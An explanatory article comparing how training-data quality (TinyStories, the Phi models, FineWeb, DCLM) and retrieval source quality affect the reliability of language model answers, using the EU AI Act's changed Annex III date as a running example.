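# Source quality in pretraining and at retrieval: which makes language model answers more reliable?

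## What does source quality mean, and where does it enter a model's answer?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its answers to factual questions draw on the text it was trained on and, in many systems, on documents the system looks up after the question arrives. Either can introduce errors, so developers can try to improve the training text, the documents their systems look up, or both.

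### Learning a fact and looking it up

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers assemble a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and software splits it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way. It also learns falsehoods, because training rewards matching the text and has no way to check whether the text is true. What the model can later recall from its weights, without looking anything up, is called its parametric knowledge.

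A model's knowledge from training stops changing when training ends. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, list the consequences: the knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or out of date; the model tends to invent an answer when it doesn't have one; and even when its answer is right, it cannot point to the passage the answer came from. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

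Software prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. It splits them into chunks, passages short enough to search and to hand to a model. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a small pipeline with chunks of 80 to 140 tokens, about a paragraph each. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers (384 in that pipeline), and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists go into an index that a program can search quickly. The indexed collection is called the datastore.

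When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into numbers too, and the system fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) treats this search as the main decision in the system because it determines which parts of the collection the language model will see. Many systems also run a keyword search, which is more reliable for names and reference numbers. Closeness is only a rough guide to relevance, as *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) notes, so builders often add a reranker, a slower but more accurate second model that reorders the candidates. The system adds the best candidates to the language model's input alongside the question, and the language model writes an answer, often with citations.

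The steps in the standard design select passages for relevance, and none of them checks whether a passage is true or who wrote it. A builder can, however, keep the author and date attached to each chunk, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends.

A datastore holds only what somebody put into it. Live web search needs no prepared collection. The model writes queries, a search engine returns pages, and the model picks the ones to use. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, built both kinds of system for an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. In one mode, Google's Gemini models answered from about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved. In the other, the model searched the open web itself, with instructions that recommended a list of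 trusted domains but did not enforce it. The newest article in the archive dated from 2013. The web had plenty of material on the events of 2026, but nobody at the service had vetted it.

### Three meanings of quality

People who build training corpora usually use "quality" to mean teaching value, or how useful the data are for training a model. In *What is data quality?*, Xie defines data as good if a model trained on them scores well on the tasks its users care about. He applies this definition to the process that generates the data rather than to single documents. If the best document on the web existed in a million copies, a developer who picked the million highest-scoring documents would get the same text a million times. Xie also lists features that make an individual document look good, such as sound grammar, little repetition, plenty of general facts and visible reasoning. The list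 doesn't include truth, unless the word "facts" is taken to imply it. Developers also sought teaching value when they trained the small TinyStories and Phi models on simple or textbook-like prose.

A source is trustworthy to the degree that its author's expertise, an editor's checks or an institution's record justifies relying on claims the reader has not verified. This is separate from truth, which is a property of statements. Einarsson and colleagues treat trustworthiness as its own dimension of information quality, beside accuracy, currency and relevance, because an accurate answer can still rest on a source its reader would not accept.

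A text can have one of these properties without the others, as a recent change in the law shows. The EU's AI Act places obligations on "high-risk" systems, including systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. Those obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027. If a language model wrote a fluent, well-organised lesson on the Act with the old date in it, another model could learn a good deal from the prose and reasoning, but the date would be wrong and no accountable author would stand behind it. An anonymous forum comment consisting of "annex 3 = 2 dec 2027 now" would be true, but it would teach almost nothing and a reader would have no reason to believe it.

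The remaining case, an error in a trustworthy source, has a real example. In the *AI Act* implementation timeline that the European Parliament's research service maintains, Tristan Marcelin dates the adoption of the amending law to 29 May 2026. The legislative text from the Council of the EU (2026) records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The timeline is about as trustworthy as a secondary source gets, and its start dates are right, but the adoption date appears to be a slip.

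### How to measure a reliable answer

Reliability also has several meanings, and the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model answers *c* questions correctly, gets *i* wrong and declines to answer *a*. Accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right, c / (c + i + a). *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) pairs this with accuracy on the questions the model attempted, c / (c + i), and combines the two in an F-score, 2c / (2c + 2i + a). Accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a lucky guess earns a point and "I do not know" earns none. For this reason, *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, reports what a model knows separately from what it does when it does not know.

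A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model. The hallucination rate has no single definition. *KGHaluBench* (2026) counts hallucinated answers as a share of all answers. On that test, two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the subject correctly in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard instead divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it should have abstained. By that definition, the rates above are about 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

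A low rate doesn't show how many questions a model can answer correctly. In September 2026 the lowest rate on that leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, which hardly ever gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the benchmark's main score to count both right and wrong answers. Across 6,000 questions, it rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100 where zero means as many right as wrong. The best model in their 2025 paper scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 67% of questions correctly.

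Those figures concern recall. When a system retrieves documents, evaluators also assess groundedness, which is whether the supplied documents support the answer. *Orbit AI* (2026), a study of question answering inside companies, calls this faithfulness and separates it from correctness, since a response can contain the expected answer alongside unsupported claims. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), evaluators broke each answer into single claims and judged where each came from and whether it was right. This distinguishes a reading error, such as misstating the number of restaurants in the supplied text, from a made-up fact about the neighbourhood, which a single score for the whole answer does not separate. Some writers call both errors hallucinations, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) records. Correct citation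 is a stricter requirement still, because the link has to lead to a real document that supports the particular sentence citing it.

An answer can pass every test of grounding and citation and still be false. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact within 24 hours, he told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) classes the case as an AI incident. An answer that repeated the ranking and linked to Germain's page would be fully grounded and correctly cited. Einarsson and colleagues write that grounding "moves the problem rather than removing it".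 A rival reporter later invented her own contest to displace Germain in the answers, but failed. Germain thinks this was because more pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was untrue.

### One question, five ways to go wrong

Suppose that in December 2026 a company whose product falls under Annex III asks a chatbot when the AI Act's high-risk rules will start to apply to it. The right answer is 2 December 2027. The chatbot could wrongly answer 2 August 2026 for several reasons.

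**The model never learned the fact.** Its training data ended before the amending law appeared in July 2026, so its weights contain either the old date or no date. Without retrieval, the best it can do is decline to answer.

**The model learned the fact wrongly.** In this case, the training data run into the autumn of 2026, but they contain two years of guidance with the old date and only a few months of guidance with the new one. The unofficial website *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns that most guidance still describes the Act as it stood before the change. The site is a weak source for a claim about "most" guidance, though the pattern would be expected after any amendment. A model may well learn the old date because it appears more often in the training data.

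The system retrieved a bad source, a consultant's explainer from 2025, and the model reported its contents accurately. A short notice from the trade federation Leaseurope, with the old and new dates side by side, would have prevented the error.

**The right source was available, but the system did not retrieve it.** The decisive clause amends "Article 113" and never uses the name "AI Act", so a question in everyday words may not match it well. Splitting the text into passages can also separate the date from the line that explains which systems it covers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* includes a check for answers lost this way before any search begins. The system may also not search at all. Some designs let the model determine whether it needs to search, and Tang and colleagues note that models are poor at estimating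 the limits of their own knowledge.

**The model misread a good source.** Parliament's timeline contains both 2 August 2026, which is still the Act's general date of application, and 2 December 2027, the date for Annex III. A person or model reading it carelessly could give the general date for Annex III.

The company sees the same wrong date every time, and so does an evaluator who checks only final answers. Tang and colleagues criticise checking only final answers because it does not distinguish evidence the system never found from evidence the model ignored. The distinction matters in practice because the two failures have different remedies.

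| Failure | Better training data | Better retrieval sources |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Helps with facts older than the end of the training data | Helps, by supplying the fact |
| Learned wrongly | Helps directly | Helps if the model follows the document over its memory |
| Bad source retrieved | Helps only if it makes the model a better judge of sources | Helps directly |
| Right source not retrieved | Little effect, except on the model's own search decisions | Helps if the document was missing or hard to find; otherwise the search needs repair |
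| Source misread | May help, by making the model a better reader | Helps a little, if the documents are clearer |

The claim examined here is that developers should improve the reliability of sources at retrieval as well as in training. On this view, even a model with excellent training data will often answer from whatever its search returns, so the trustworthiness of those documents needs separate attention.

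## What did TinyStories and the Phi models show about better training data?

Much of the evidence for better training data comes from small models. From 2023, researchers at Microsoft trained a series of them on text that larger language models had written or selected, and several matched models many times their size on standard tests. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that synthetic data, meaning training text that a language model wrote, is now a standard part of training large models too.

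### TinyStories and the problem of breadth

Language models with about 125 million parameters (weights), such as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of consistent English, however long they trained. Eldan and Li (2023) investigated why in *TinyStories*. English might be too complicated for a model that small, or the training text might cover too much. A model that learns from Wikipedia, for example, has to store facts about thousands of subjects while it is still learning how sentences work. Eldan and Li suspected that this variety overwhelmed small models, so they tested the idea by building a corpus that had grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning, but very little breadth.

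Eldan and Li asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's large models at the time, to write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know. The main difficulty was repetition, since a model given the same request thousands of times keeps writing much the same story. To vary the stories, they compiled about 1,500 simple words and required each story to use a noun, a verb and an adjective drawn at random from the list. They also drew random features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. When asked for a story with a bad ending that used "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a storm brings the roof down.

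The usual benchmarks were of little use because a story has no single right answer, so Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade the small models' work as a teacher would. They wrote about 50 story openings, many of which ended mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 scored the completions out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening.

The largest models that Eldan and Li trained on the stories, with roughly 80 million parameters, scored almost as well as GPT-4 on grammar and consistency, though not on creativity. A model with fewer than 10 million parameters scored 7.7 for grammar and 8.0 for consistency, compared with 6.4 and 6.0 for GPT-2 large, which has 774 million. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and even a model with a single layer scored 7.8 and 7.5, although it was noticeably worse at following instructions.

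In one example from TinyStories, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face, and the model has to continue from "The soup is". GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, continued with "too old", after which Tom scowls and tells her, "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter". A model with 28 million parameters, trained on the TinyStories dataset, wrote "very bitter. She does not like it." In its version, Tom then apologises and finds her some bread and cheese.

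Eldan and Li also tried prompts that called for a fact or a simple inference. In one, the model had to complete a sentence about where Alice goes when she gets home tired. A model with only 2.5 million parameters answered "to bed", and GPT-2 XL answered "outside". In another, Lily's mother refuses her a dog. The same small model continued with Lily asking for a dog again, while one with 33 million parameters continued with her asking for a cat. Knowledge of facts seemed to depend mostly on the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Keeping track of the story depended more on the number of layers.

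Eldan and Li's corpus was both cleaner and far narrower than the web, so their results don't show how much each difference mattered. Their hypothesis was about narrowness, and their example of a corpus that might overwhelm a small model was Wikipedia, which is well edited but broad. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to train similar models on broad but clean text and on narrow but messy text. The test also favoured their models, because its story openings matched the style of the TinyStories corpus, while GPT-2 had been trained on web text. The distinction between cleanness and narrowness matters for factual questions. A developer can make a storytelling model small by training it on a narrow range of text, but a model that answers the public's questions needs breadth.

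### phi-1 and the textbook recipe

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, took TinyStories as evidence about data quality and applied the idea to the more useful task of writing short Python functions from a description. They argued that human-written code from the web is poor training material because much of it depends on other files or consists of settings that compute nothing, and the instructive parts are often buried in badly documented functions. They wanted text with the qualities of a good textbook.

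The team started with about 35 billion tokens of Python from The Stack, a public collection of code, and from the programming forum StackOverflow. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. The team then trained a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, to predict GPT-4's ratings for the rest, and kept about 6 billion tokens. They added just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5, varying the topic and intended reader so that the books would differ. They trained the model on this material for about eight passes.

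After pretraining, the model went through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on data for a particular task. The fine-tuning data were 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5. Each exercise described a function and gave a solution.

The finished model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters. On its first attempt at each problem, it solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python functions, and 55.5% of MBPP, a collection of basic Python programs. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6% and 52.7%. Pretraining phi-1 took under four days on eight GPUs.

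Gunasekar and colleagues also trained a smaller version with 350 million parameters, and its scores show what each ingredient added.

| Training data (350-million-parameter model) | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% |
| Filtered code | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and synthetic textbooks | 20.1% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on synthetic exercises | 45% |

The filter added more than five points with well under half as many training steps. This is the paper's cleanest evidence that data quality helps, because people wrote the remaining code and GPT-4 influenced only which code was kept. The textbooks mentioned in the title added a little over two points. More than half of the final score came from the exercises, which have the same form as HumanEval problems, with a function described and the code left for the model to fill in.

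The exercises did more than prepare phi-1 for the test. After fine-tuning, it also wrote better programs with Pygame and Tkinter, two libraries for games and windows that did not appear in the exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that the exercises helped the model to organise what it had already learned in pretraining. Their evidence is worked examples rather than scores, but the examples are clear enough.

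"Textbook quality" text could still contain errors. Gunasekar and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5's output had a "high error rate", and they remark on how well phi-1 coded despite it. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model gave correct answers even though every example in its training data contained an error. Mistakes probably vary from one exercise to the next while the correct pattern recurs, so the model mostly learns the pattern. A model would be more likely to learn a wrong date that hundreds of documents repeat.

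phi-1 had weaknesses as well. It knew little about less common software packages, and its performance fell substantially when the prompt contained grammatical mistakes. Gunasekar and colleagues attribute the second problem to training text that was too uniform in style.

### From code to general knowledge

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to common sense and general knowledge with phi-1.5, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They kept the model at 1.3 billion parameters and added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic prose to phi-1's data. To vary the prose, they selected 20,000 topics and included samples of web text in their prompts to the model that generated it. The only human-written text in the corpus was the filtered code from phi-1.

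Li and colleagues also trained two comparison models. Phi-1.5-web-only was trained on filtered web text and code, with no synthetic data, and phi-1.5-web was trained on a mixture of all three. A fourth model, Falcon-RW, is a useful baseline because it is the same size and was trained on the full web collection that they filtered to get most of their web text.

| Model (1.3 billion parameters) | WinoGrande (common sense) | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school maths) |
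|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW | 60.7% | 63.3% | 46.6% | 25.9% | under 3% |
| phi-1.5-web-only | 60.4% | 66.6% | 47.8% | 30.9% | under 3% |
| phi-1.5 | 73.4% | 75.6% | 47.6% | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| phi-1.5-web | 74.0% | 76.1% | 48.4% | 37.9% | 44.6% |

Filtering helped modestly. The web-only model used 15% of Falcon-RW's web data and did about as well as Falcon-RW or a few points better. The large gains came with the synthetic text, especially in mathematics, where the Phi models answered by writing a short program. The synthetic text made no difference on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues say arguably depends more on memorised knowledge than the other benchmarks do. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, phi-1.5 was still well behind the larger Llama2-7B, which scored 45.3%.

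Leaving out web data seems to have made phi-1.5 less likely to produce toxic or biased text, a benefit that ordinary benchmarks do not measure. Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts to provoke such text and graded the answers by hand. phi-1.5 failed on 34, compared with 54 for Llama2-7B and 50 for Falcon-7B. It was still not a safe model, but nobody had specifically trained it to be cautious, so the difference presumably comes from its training data.

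Microsoft made the next models larger. phi-2 had 2.7 billion parameters, and *Fine-Tuned Small Language Model for Synthetic Clinical Data Generation* (2026), which uses phi-2 to produce artificial health data, attributes the model's performance to both scaling and careful curation. phi-3 again used a large amount of web text. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes two stages of pretraining, the first mostly on heavily filtered web pages for general knowledge and the second aimed at reasoning and particular skills. Most of the text in the second stage was synthetic.

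### What went into phi-4

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method. phi-4 is much larger than the TinyStories models, with 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens, counting repeats. Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text has advantages over human text. A person may work out a maths problem elsewhere and then write the answer at the top of the page, so a model trained on that page must predict the answer before it has seen any of the reasoning. When a language model writes the text, it predicts each token from the tokens before it.

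They also argue that rewriting a web forum post in the style of an assistant's answer makes its facts easier for a model to recall in a chat. Forum posts and chatbot conversations differ a lot in style, so a model may treat a fact that appears only in forum posts as unlikely to come up in a chat and fail to produce it there.

Abdin and colleagues set four requirements for the synthetic text. It should cover the subtopics of each field, include difficult and unusual cases, reason step by step, and be accurate, meaning that code runs, proofs are valid and explanations agree with established knowledge. They followed these requirements to create 50 types of dataset, totalling about 400 billion tokens. Most began with seeds, passages from web pages, books and code that scored well for factual content and reasoning. A model turned each seed into exercises or discussions, then criticised and revised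 its own drafts.

Code was the easiest to check, because the team could run it. For questions without a reliable answer, they had a model answer several times. They discarded the question if all the answers agreed, because it was probably too easy, or if the answers varied widely. Otherwise, they took the most common answer as correct. This works well for mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from each other. It works less well for facts, because a model that has learned a false date can give the same date every time.

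Human text mattered more to phi-4 than the model's reputation suggests. Questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones, and small errors in the seeds, the texts a model worked from to write new documents, severely damaged those documents. This seems to contradict phi-1's tolerance for mistakes in its exercises. The difference is probably that an error in a seed spreads to everything a model writes from it, while phi-1's mistakes were each confined to one exercise.

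To choose the proportions, the team ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient and hold the others fixed. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, keeping code and specially acquired sources at a quarter of the total and varying how the rest was divided. The table shows the difference in points between each mixture and the final one.

| How the three quarters were divided | MMLU | MATH (competition problems) | HumanEval | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Average of eight tests |
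|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally: synthetic, web, rewritten web | −3.3 | −5.4 | −1.2 | +3.3 | −2.2 |
| Mainly synthetic | +3.3 | +4.0 | −6.1 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| Synthetic and rewritten web | +0.6 | +1.2 | −1.2 | −3.7 | +0.4 |
| Synthetic and web | −0.6 | −0.7 | −4.3 | +6.9 | 0.0 |

The mixtures' average scores are close, and two of the rejected mixtures did slightly better than the one Microsoft used. More synthetic text generally helped with exam questions and mathematics, while ordinary web text helped with trivia. A larger experimental model trained without web text scored 14.8 points lower than phi-3 on TriviaQA but 12.1 points higher on HumanEval. Abdin and colleagues accepted a slightly lower average score to protect knowledge. The training tokens in the final mixture were 40% synthetic text, 15% filtered web pages, 15% rewritten web pages, 20% code, and 10% text from sources such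 as academic papers and books.

phi-4's architecture is nearly the same as that of the 14-billion-parameter phi-3, so the two make a fair comparison of training methods. On MATH the score rose from 44.6% to 80.4%. Pretraining data can claim only part of that. When the team compared the two models straight after pretraining, with a different way of asking the questions, phi-4 led by 8.9 points on MATH. The later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant had changed too, and it probably accounts for much of the rest.

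Microsoft kept to the same approach in 2025 and 2026. It released Phi-4-reasoning, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, in April 2025 and a version that also reads images in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026). For the image model, staff reviewed a sample of each public dataset, usually for five to ten minutes, and sorted the datasets by what was wrong with them. Where the questions were good but the answers were wrong, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini write new answers. They dropped datasets where too many errors remained. Microsoft trained the model on 200 billion tokens of image and text data, compared with more than a trillion for several competitors, according to its *Phi-4-reasoning-vision and the lessons of training a multimodal reasoning model*.

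That post also gives the training text of the underlying phi-4 as 400 billion unique tokens, which understates the total. That figure matches the synthetic text alone, while the sources that Abdin and colleagues list add up to about 3.3 trillion.

### Had the models seen the test?

When a small model beats much larger ones, people may suspect contamination, meaning that the training data included the test questions or close copies of them. In September 2023, Rylan Schaeffer illustrated the problem with a satirical paper, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, about a tiny model with superb benchmark scores whose training data consisted of the benchmarks. The paper illustrates why benchmark scores alone could not rule out contamination, though it isn't evidence about what Microsoft did.

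phi-1 was open to the suspicion because of its exercises. GPT-3.5 could have met HumanEval, or problems very like it, in its own training and reproduced them in different words. Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for runs of 13 words that appeared both in an exercise and in a HumanEval question. They found four, all of them coincidences of phrasing. Since this method misses anything reworded, they went on to a more demanding test. They measured how closely each exercise resembled each HumanEval problem in meaning and in the structure of its code, deleted the close matches, and trained phi-1 again on what was left. At the strictest setting they removed 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises.

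| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without close matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a close match in the exercises | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 48 without one | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

Gunasekar and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, where the retrained model still leads StarCoder, here run with a prompt that improves its score. The middle row is more revealing because phi-1 has no lead on problems unlike the exercises, where the three models solved 14, 13 and 15 out of 48. The less strict settings give similar results, with the retrained model a few points ahead of StarCoder on the dissimilar problems. Those problems are harder for every model, but phi-1's score fell by 30 points between the two groups and StarCoder's by less than 15. Some of phi-1's advantage therefore came from training on the kind of problem that HumanEval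 contains.

A further test supports the same conclusion. A separate team, with no access to the exercises, wrote 50 deliberately odd programming problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, though Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score "significantly higher". Phi-1 had scored 37% before it was fine-tuned on the exercises, so they taught it something that carried over to unfamiliar problems. Matching StarCoder was a considerable achievement, since StarCoder had twelve times as many parameters and well over a hundred times as much training text, but it was a smaller achievement than the HumanEval scores implied.

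Even without copying benchmark questions, a developer who generates millions of school maths problems for training may produce a model that is better at one benchmark's style of question than at mathematics in general. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for this by writing new problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Models from the Phi family were among those that did consistently worse on the new set, a sign of overfitting to the old one. They still solved many of the new problems, which they could not have done by memorising answers.

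For phi-4, Microsoft tightened its screening for test questions and produced better evidence of the model's ability. Abdin and colleagues tested it on the American maths competitions of November 2024, which took place after they had collected all their training data, and they ran the model only after fixing its settings. phi-4 scored above several much larger models, so leaked questions are a poor explanation for its mathematical ability.

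Phi-4's strengths are uneven, though. Abdin and colleagues compared it with Qwen 2.5, an open model of the same size. Phi-4 scored 13 points higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 10 points lower on DROP, a reading test, and almost 16 lower on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. On the team's own unpublished benchmark, it scored higher than Qwen and slightly lower than GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheaper model. A model trained mostly on exercises and worked solutions seems to do best on questions that resemble them.

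### Good text or a good teacher?

The harder objection is that the abilities are real but may not have come from the quality of the training text. Training a small model on a stronger model's output is a form of distillation, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability. GPT-3.5 wrote phi-1's textbooks and exercises, so phi-1 may have done well because it was imitating a model that could already program well, and the "textbook quality" of the prose may have mattered little. *Phi-4 Technical Report* comes close to accepting this for the earlier Phi models, which it says "largely *distill* the capabilities of a teacher model".

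Abdin and colleagues claim that phi-4 is different because it surpasses its teacher, GPT-4o. It beats GPT-4o on two of the 13 benchmarks they report, GPQA and MATH, and trails on the other 11. phi-1 also beat GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, by 50.6% to 47%. A student model can overtake its teacher if it trains on a selection of the teacher's best work. Running the code, keeping the majority answer and discarding the failures gives a training set that is better than the teacher's typical output. phi-4's two wins therefore show that selection added something, but not how well the model would have done without GPT-4o.

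A direct test would hold the style of the text constant and vary the strength of the model that writes it. Niklaus and colleagues came close to this by having models of various sizes rewrite the same kind of web text as maths problems with worked solutions. They mixed each result half and half with ordinary web pages and trained a new model, the student, with 1.2 billion parameters on each mixture. The biggest writer did not produce the best student, which it should have done if ability simply passed from writer to student. With Google's Gemma 3 models as writers, the student's average over 12 benchmarks was 13.8 when the writer had 270 million parameters, 15.3 at 1 billion and 14.8 at 27 billion. Training on DCLM, the best of the ready-made datasets they compared, gave 13.8. Larger students, up to 6.2 billion parameters, also gained little or nothing consistent from writers above 1 billion.

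This is good evidence that form matters in its own right, as Microsoft's researchers had said. All four formats that Niklaus and colleagues designed (maths problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions with answers) beat DCLM, whereas rewriting the page in the style of Wikipedia did not. But the experiment tested only rewriting, where the page supplies the content. GPT-3.5 had to supply most of the content of the Phi textbooks itself, and using a stronger model would probably matter more there. Even in rewriting, size mattered for one complicated prompt that required planning, where a model with 4 billion parameters wrote more useful text than one with 1 billion.

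Training on textbook-like text written by a model does not always produce good results. Niklaus and colleagues also tested Cosmopedia, an open attempt to imitate the Phi textbooks. Models trained on it averaged 10.3, well below those trained on DCLM, which is filtered web text. Microsoft has never released all the details of its own synthetic data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference between that data and Cosmopedia lies in the prompts, the choice of topics or the strength of the model that wrote the text.

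*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that pipelines of this type typically depend on frontier models, the most capable available, to generate the text. A company building a frontier model has no stronger model to use for this. A model trained on the generated text may also learn the factual errors of the model that generated it, even if the text explains things well.

Microsoft no longer follows a single policy on synthetic training data. In 2026 its AI division trained a much larger model with no synthetic text in pretraining and no distillation from other companies' models, and it tried to remove machine-written pages from the web data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) explains the choice by saying that ability acquired by imitation "lacks the steerability and robustness" needed for long runs of further training. The model learned from 30 trillion tokens of human text and went through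 extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. It scored 97% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard maths competition. Synthetic textbooks are evidently not necessary for strong reasoning at that scale, but the team reports no version trained with them, so it is unclear whether they would have helped.

Microsoft AI also cautions that the benefits of a new dataset often shrink as the computing budget grows. Most of the careful comparisons above used models with 350 million to 14 billion parameters, so their gains may not carry over to the largest models. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft also replaced one of the small Phi models, Phi-4-mini, in its Edge browser in November 2026. The replacement, Aion Instruct, has 2.3 billion parameters, and the company describes it as smaller, faster and of comparable quality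 on everyday tasks.

Even allowing for the objections, suitable training text lets a small model learn to write simple programs and solve school maths problems with far less data and computing power than researchers thought necessary in early 2023. phi-1's results on unfamiliar problems support this for code even on the most sceptical reading, and phi-4's competition scores support a similar claim for mathematics. It is still unsettled how much of the gain comes from clear exposition, how much from a narrower syllabus and how much from the teacher model, but the filtering results for phi-1 and the rewriting experiments suggest that the text itself accounts for some of it.

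None of this work tested whether trustworthy sources make a model more truthful. GPT-4 graded candidate training code for phi-1 by what a student could learn from it. phi-4's developers sought out research papers and licensed books, but chose them largely for their dense reasoning. No ablation compares reliable sources with unreliable ones of equal teaching value.

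## Does filtering web text help models in general?

Web pages supply most pretraining text, and there are too many for anyone to read. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages collected since 2007, and discard most of it. phi-1's filter sorted only code, but in 2024 two open projects built filters for general web text and published the details.

### Building and testing a filter

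Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, built one of them, FineWeb. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and used simple rules to drop adult sites, pages not in English and pages with many repeated lines. They also removed near-copies, but only within each snapshot. When they tried removing copies across all 96, a tenth of a 2013 snapshot survived. That tenth was worse training text than the part they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords, apparently because people copy useful pages more often. The finished collection had 15 trillion tokens.

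The team used Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt focused on school-level knowledge so that the scores would not favour technical pages such as research abstracts. As with phi-1, the team then trained a much smaller model to predict the large model's scores. This was a linear regression on the numbers that an embedding model produces for each page, trained on 410,000 of the scored pages and tested on the other 50,000. Even with this smaller model, scoring FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours.

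Penedo and colleagues kept only pages that scored at least 3. They chose this threshold as the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning, which gained from strict filtering, and tests such as HellaSwag. It left 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later dataset built from FineWeb.

Finally, they trained models that differed only in their data. Each had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised the score on ARC's school science questions from 46% to 57% and the MMLU score from 33% to 37%. Guessing alone scores 25% on MMLU, so the margin over guessing rose from 8 points to 12.

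The filter also changed the subject matter. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, finance and law. A company that wants to know when the AI Act applies to it would prefer a larger share on law.

### What should good text look like?

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), usually called DCLM, turned the matched comparison into a public contest. It supplied 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and fixed the training recipe for models of several sizes, up to 7 billion parameters. Entrants could change only the data, so a better score had to come from better data.

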